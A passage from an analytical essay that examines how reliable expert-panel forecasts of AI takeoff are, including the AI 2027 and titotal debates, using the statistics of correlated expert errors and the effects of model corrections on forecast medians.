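Low response rates can distort larger surveys in the same way. About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. If 60% of those respondents held some view, the share among everyone contacted could be as low as 9%, if none of the others held it, or as high as 94%, if all of them did. The actual error is probably much smaller because AI Impacts, unlike someone surveying friends, took care not to attract mainly people with strong opinions about AI.

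Kokotajlo and Lifland could reply that they wanted well-informed people, not a representative sample. That is reasonable, since staff at leading companies see results before anyone else. But a panel chosen this way lacks the guarantee that random selection provides, so the forecaster has to argue that its members know more and aren't simply more enthusiastic.

### The errors that experts share

Taylor Lunt, the blogger who called the takeoff forecast guesswork, accepted that combining several forecasts usually works better than picking one at random. But Lunt argued that the average of several guesses is still a guess, and could be wildly wrong, especially if the guesses are correlated and wrong in the same direction. Lunt asked why the step from SAR to superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) should take people 19 years rather than one month or 1,000 years.

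The mathematics of averaging mostly supports Lunt. Suppose each expert's error has a variance of σ², and any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ. The part of the error that they all share then has a variance of ρσ², and the part specific to each expert has a variance of (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging n experts shrinks only the second part:

variance of the average's error = σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

The average of m independent experts would have an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal shows how many independent experts the panel is worth:

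m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that the upper limits on the information from panels whose members make correlated errors tend to be "remarkably low". If n equally accurate experts make errors with the same positive correlation ρ between each pair, their combined estimate is only as precise as that of m independent experts. As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it.

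| Correlation between errors | 5 experts are worth | 8 experts | 100 experts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8 | 100 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 1.21 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

At a correlation of 0.5, eight experts are worth 1.8 independent ones and a million are worth 2.

Suppose eight experts' estimates for a research step have a geometric mean of four years, and each expert's error has an 80% chance of being less than a factor of three. If their errors are independent, the 80% interval around the mean is about 2.7 to 5.9 years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the interval widens to 1.8 to 9.1 years. Asking a million experts with the same correlation would narrow it only to 1.8 to 8.7 years.

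The spread of the experts' answers doesn't reveal whether their errors are correlated. If the correlation is 0.5, someone who assumes the eight experts are independent and estimates the panel's error from that spread will typically get about a third of the true figure.

#### How strongly experts' answers correlate

Nobody knows how correlated experts' errors are for takeoff, because measuring that takes many forecasts with known outcomes. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) collects correlations between experts' judgments in other fields. The correlation was 0.60 among 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine who forecast how many advertising pages it would sell. It was 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. Experts may agree partly because they are right, so their errors could be less correlated than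 their judgments. Still, these figures make it hard to treat AI researchers as independent.

Broomell and Budescu trace the correlation mainly to the evidence. Experts in the same field usually see the same facts, and those facts tend to point the same way, so experts can disagree about which evidence matters most and still be wrong in the same direction. Suppose two AI researchers both base their forecasts on test scores and on the length of tasks that AI can complete. These two measures have a correlation of 0.8. One researcher gives test scores twice as much weight as task length, and the other does the reverse. If neither makes random errors, their forecasts will still correlate at about 0.98.

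Random errors lower the correlation, so a panel whose answers vary a lot may be unreliable, not independent.

Forecasters can correct for some of this. Wilson (2017), in *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*, searched a large database of elicitation studies and found that correlations between experts were common. In studies with correlated experts, methods that accounted for the correlations produced better forecasts. Wilson and Farrow (2018), in *Combining Judgements from Correlated Experts*, report similar results from 45 studies.

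But those studies included questions with known answers, so the researchers could estimate the correlation between errors. A takeoff forecaster has to guess it. Even with a correct guess, the forecaster would know only how much to widen the range, not whether the experts' shared error makes the date too early or too late.

Lunt concluded that forecasters should rely more on intuition and less on elaborate processing. But a single forecaster's error is still larger than the error of an average, even when the experts' errors are strongly correlated. For example, Lunt predicted in 2025 that at the end of 2027 AI would still be unable to make important scientific breakthroughs except by accident, but AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

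### Would a larger panel help?

Organisers of structured elicitations often settle for about ten experts. The 49 panels that Cooke and colleagues used to compare pooling rules averaged about 11. Interviewing experts properly takes a lot of time, and the formula suggests that adding more of them soon brings little extra precision. Ten experts provide 91% of the precision of an unlimited panel if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 71% if the correlation is 0.2.

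A larger panel would still fix some of the problems with the takeoff forecast:

- Several people would estimate each human-only time, not just one or two.
- A single unusual answer, such as Researcher 3's speed-up of 20, would have much less effect on the average.
- The organiser would probably hear from people who hold minority views.
- Readers could see how opinion varies between groups, such as company staff and academics.

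It wouldn't help with a mistake that the whole field makes, or with a question that nobody knows how to answer.

Choosing different kinds of experts helps more than adding similar ones. Suppose all researchers are equally accurate, and their errors have a correlation of 0.6 within AI companies, 0.6 within universities and 0.2 between the two. Eight company researchers are then as informative as 1.5 independent experts, and 100 company researchers are as informative as 1.7. Four company researchers and four academics are as informative as 2.2. Broomell and Budescu describe an older result by the psychologist Robin Hogarth that a new expert who lowers the panel's average correlation can be more valuable than a more accurate one. In practice, academics may know less about how leading companies train their models, which would cancel some of the gain.

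Using several methods helps less than adding experts. *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* compared the two only for estimates of the correlation between two quantities, and found that adding experts generally improved accuracy much more. Kokotajlo and Lifland tried three methods for the SAR's multiplier, but the same two people made the adjustments in all three.

### Mistakes in the calculation

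Even with good answers from experts, a forecaster can get the date wrong by leaving something out of the calculation. The takeoff simulation, for instance, treats the multipliers as exact. The blogger titotal found other problems in *AI 2027*'s companion forecast of when the SC will arrive.

One version of that model extends METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. It assumes that this length first doubles in 4.5 months and that each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times then add up to

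4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

so after 45 months the model predicts that AI can complete tasks of any length. As titotal pointed out, this happens whether AI starts with tasks of 15 minutes or a billionth of a second. The 10% largely determined the result, yet the simulation didn't vary it. titotal also fitted two curves to METR's data about equally well. One predicted infinitely long tasks by 2030, and the other predicted tasks of a few months.

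In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025), the forecasters agreed that many different curves fit the data and that a coding error had made the model fit the past badly. They stood by the idea that each doubling would get easier, and said they should have given it more weight. Together, the corrections suggested by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman coder (SC) from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the estimated chance of an SC by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

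#### Is a flawed model better than none?

titotal's broader objection was that people shouldn't base life decisions on a model with so little theory or data behind it. The forecasters replied that the future of AI is much less well understood than the systems physicists model, and that the only alternative to a model is unaided intuition. They think the two together work better than intuition alone. A student deciding whether to go to law school, for instance, has to assume something about AI. Somebody who ignores the question because it's speculative is in effect assuming that AI won't change legal careers any time soon.

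They also argued that errors of this size are normal in a new field, and that publishing the numbers lets other people correct them. For example, they said fixing a mistake in Tom Davidson's takeoff model moved its median from about 2040 to about 2030. *The practical value of flawed models*, a third-party response, praised titotal's technical work but called the philosophical conclusions much too confident.

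Publishing a model is worthwhile because other people can check it. titotal could find the coding error because the code was public, and the forecasters could then calculate how much it mattered, which nobody can do for an intuition. But being able to correct a model doesn't justify a narrow range. If ordinary corrections move a median by two years in one case and ten in another, a published range should leave room for the next correction.

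The forecasters adjusted for some of this by hand. Lifland's SC model gave a median of 2028, which he moved to 2030 to account for factors outside the model. FutureSearch moved its median from 2032 to 2033, partly because governments might intervene or AI companies might run into trouble. These adjustments are also guesses, but without them the forecasters would have been assuming that their models left out nothing important.

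titotal recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. The forecasters agreed, but Lifland pointed out that the phrase is hard to apply without numbers. Giving human-level AI an equal chance of arriving in each of the next 1,000 years is one kind of extreme uncertainty. Giving at least some weight to the short timelines of people at AI companies is another, and it justifies very different plans.

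### How firm is the chance of a fast takeoff?

Kokotajlo and Lifland never claimed a narrow range. Their 80% interval for artificial superintelligence (ASI) runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

They did claim to know roughly how likely a fast takeoff is. They wrote that AI would "most likely" get from SC to superintelligence within a year, but their median estimate was 13 months, which makes that slightly less likely than not.

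A well-founded probability shouldn't change much when a forecaster replaces one reasonable input with another. The step from SC to SAR provides a simple test. With Kokotajlo and Lifland's multiplier of 25 for the SAR, the step has a 68% chance of taking less than six months. The chance falls to 45% with the multiplier of 7.5 implied by the lowest of the five interview answers, and rises to 85% with the 100 implied by the highest. All three calculations use the same four years of human-only time, which did not come from a panel.

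Some of the inputs have been measured better since then, but Erdil's estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 is 20%, still far below Kokotajlo's estimate of more than 50%.

Whether a small panel is enough depends on the decision. A government deciding whether to prepare for a fast takeoff at all would probably do the same thing whether the chance was 20% or 50%, and a handful of experts may be enough to show that the chance isn't negligible. If the government would start an expensive programme at 50% but not at 20%, it would need better evidence than another small panel could provide.
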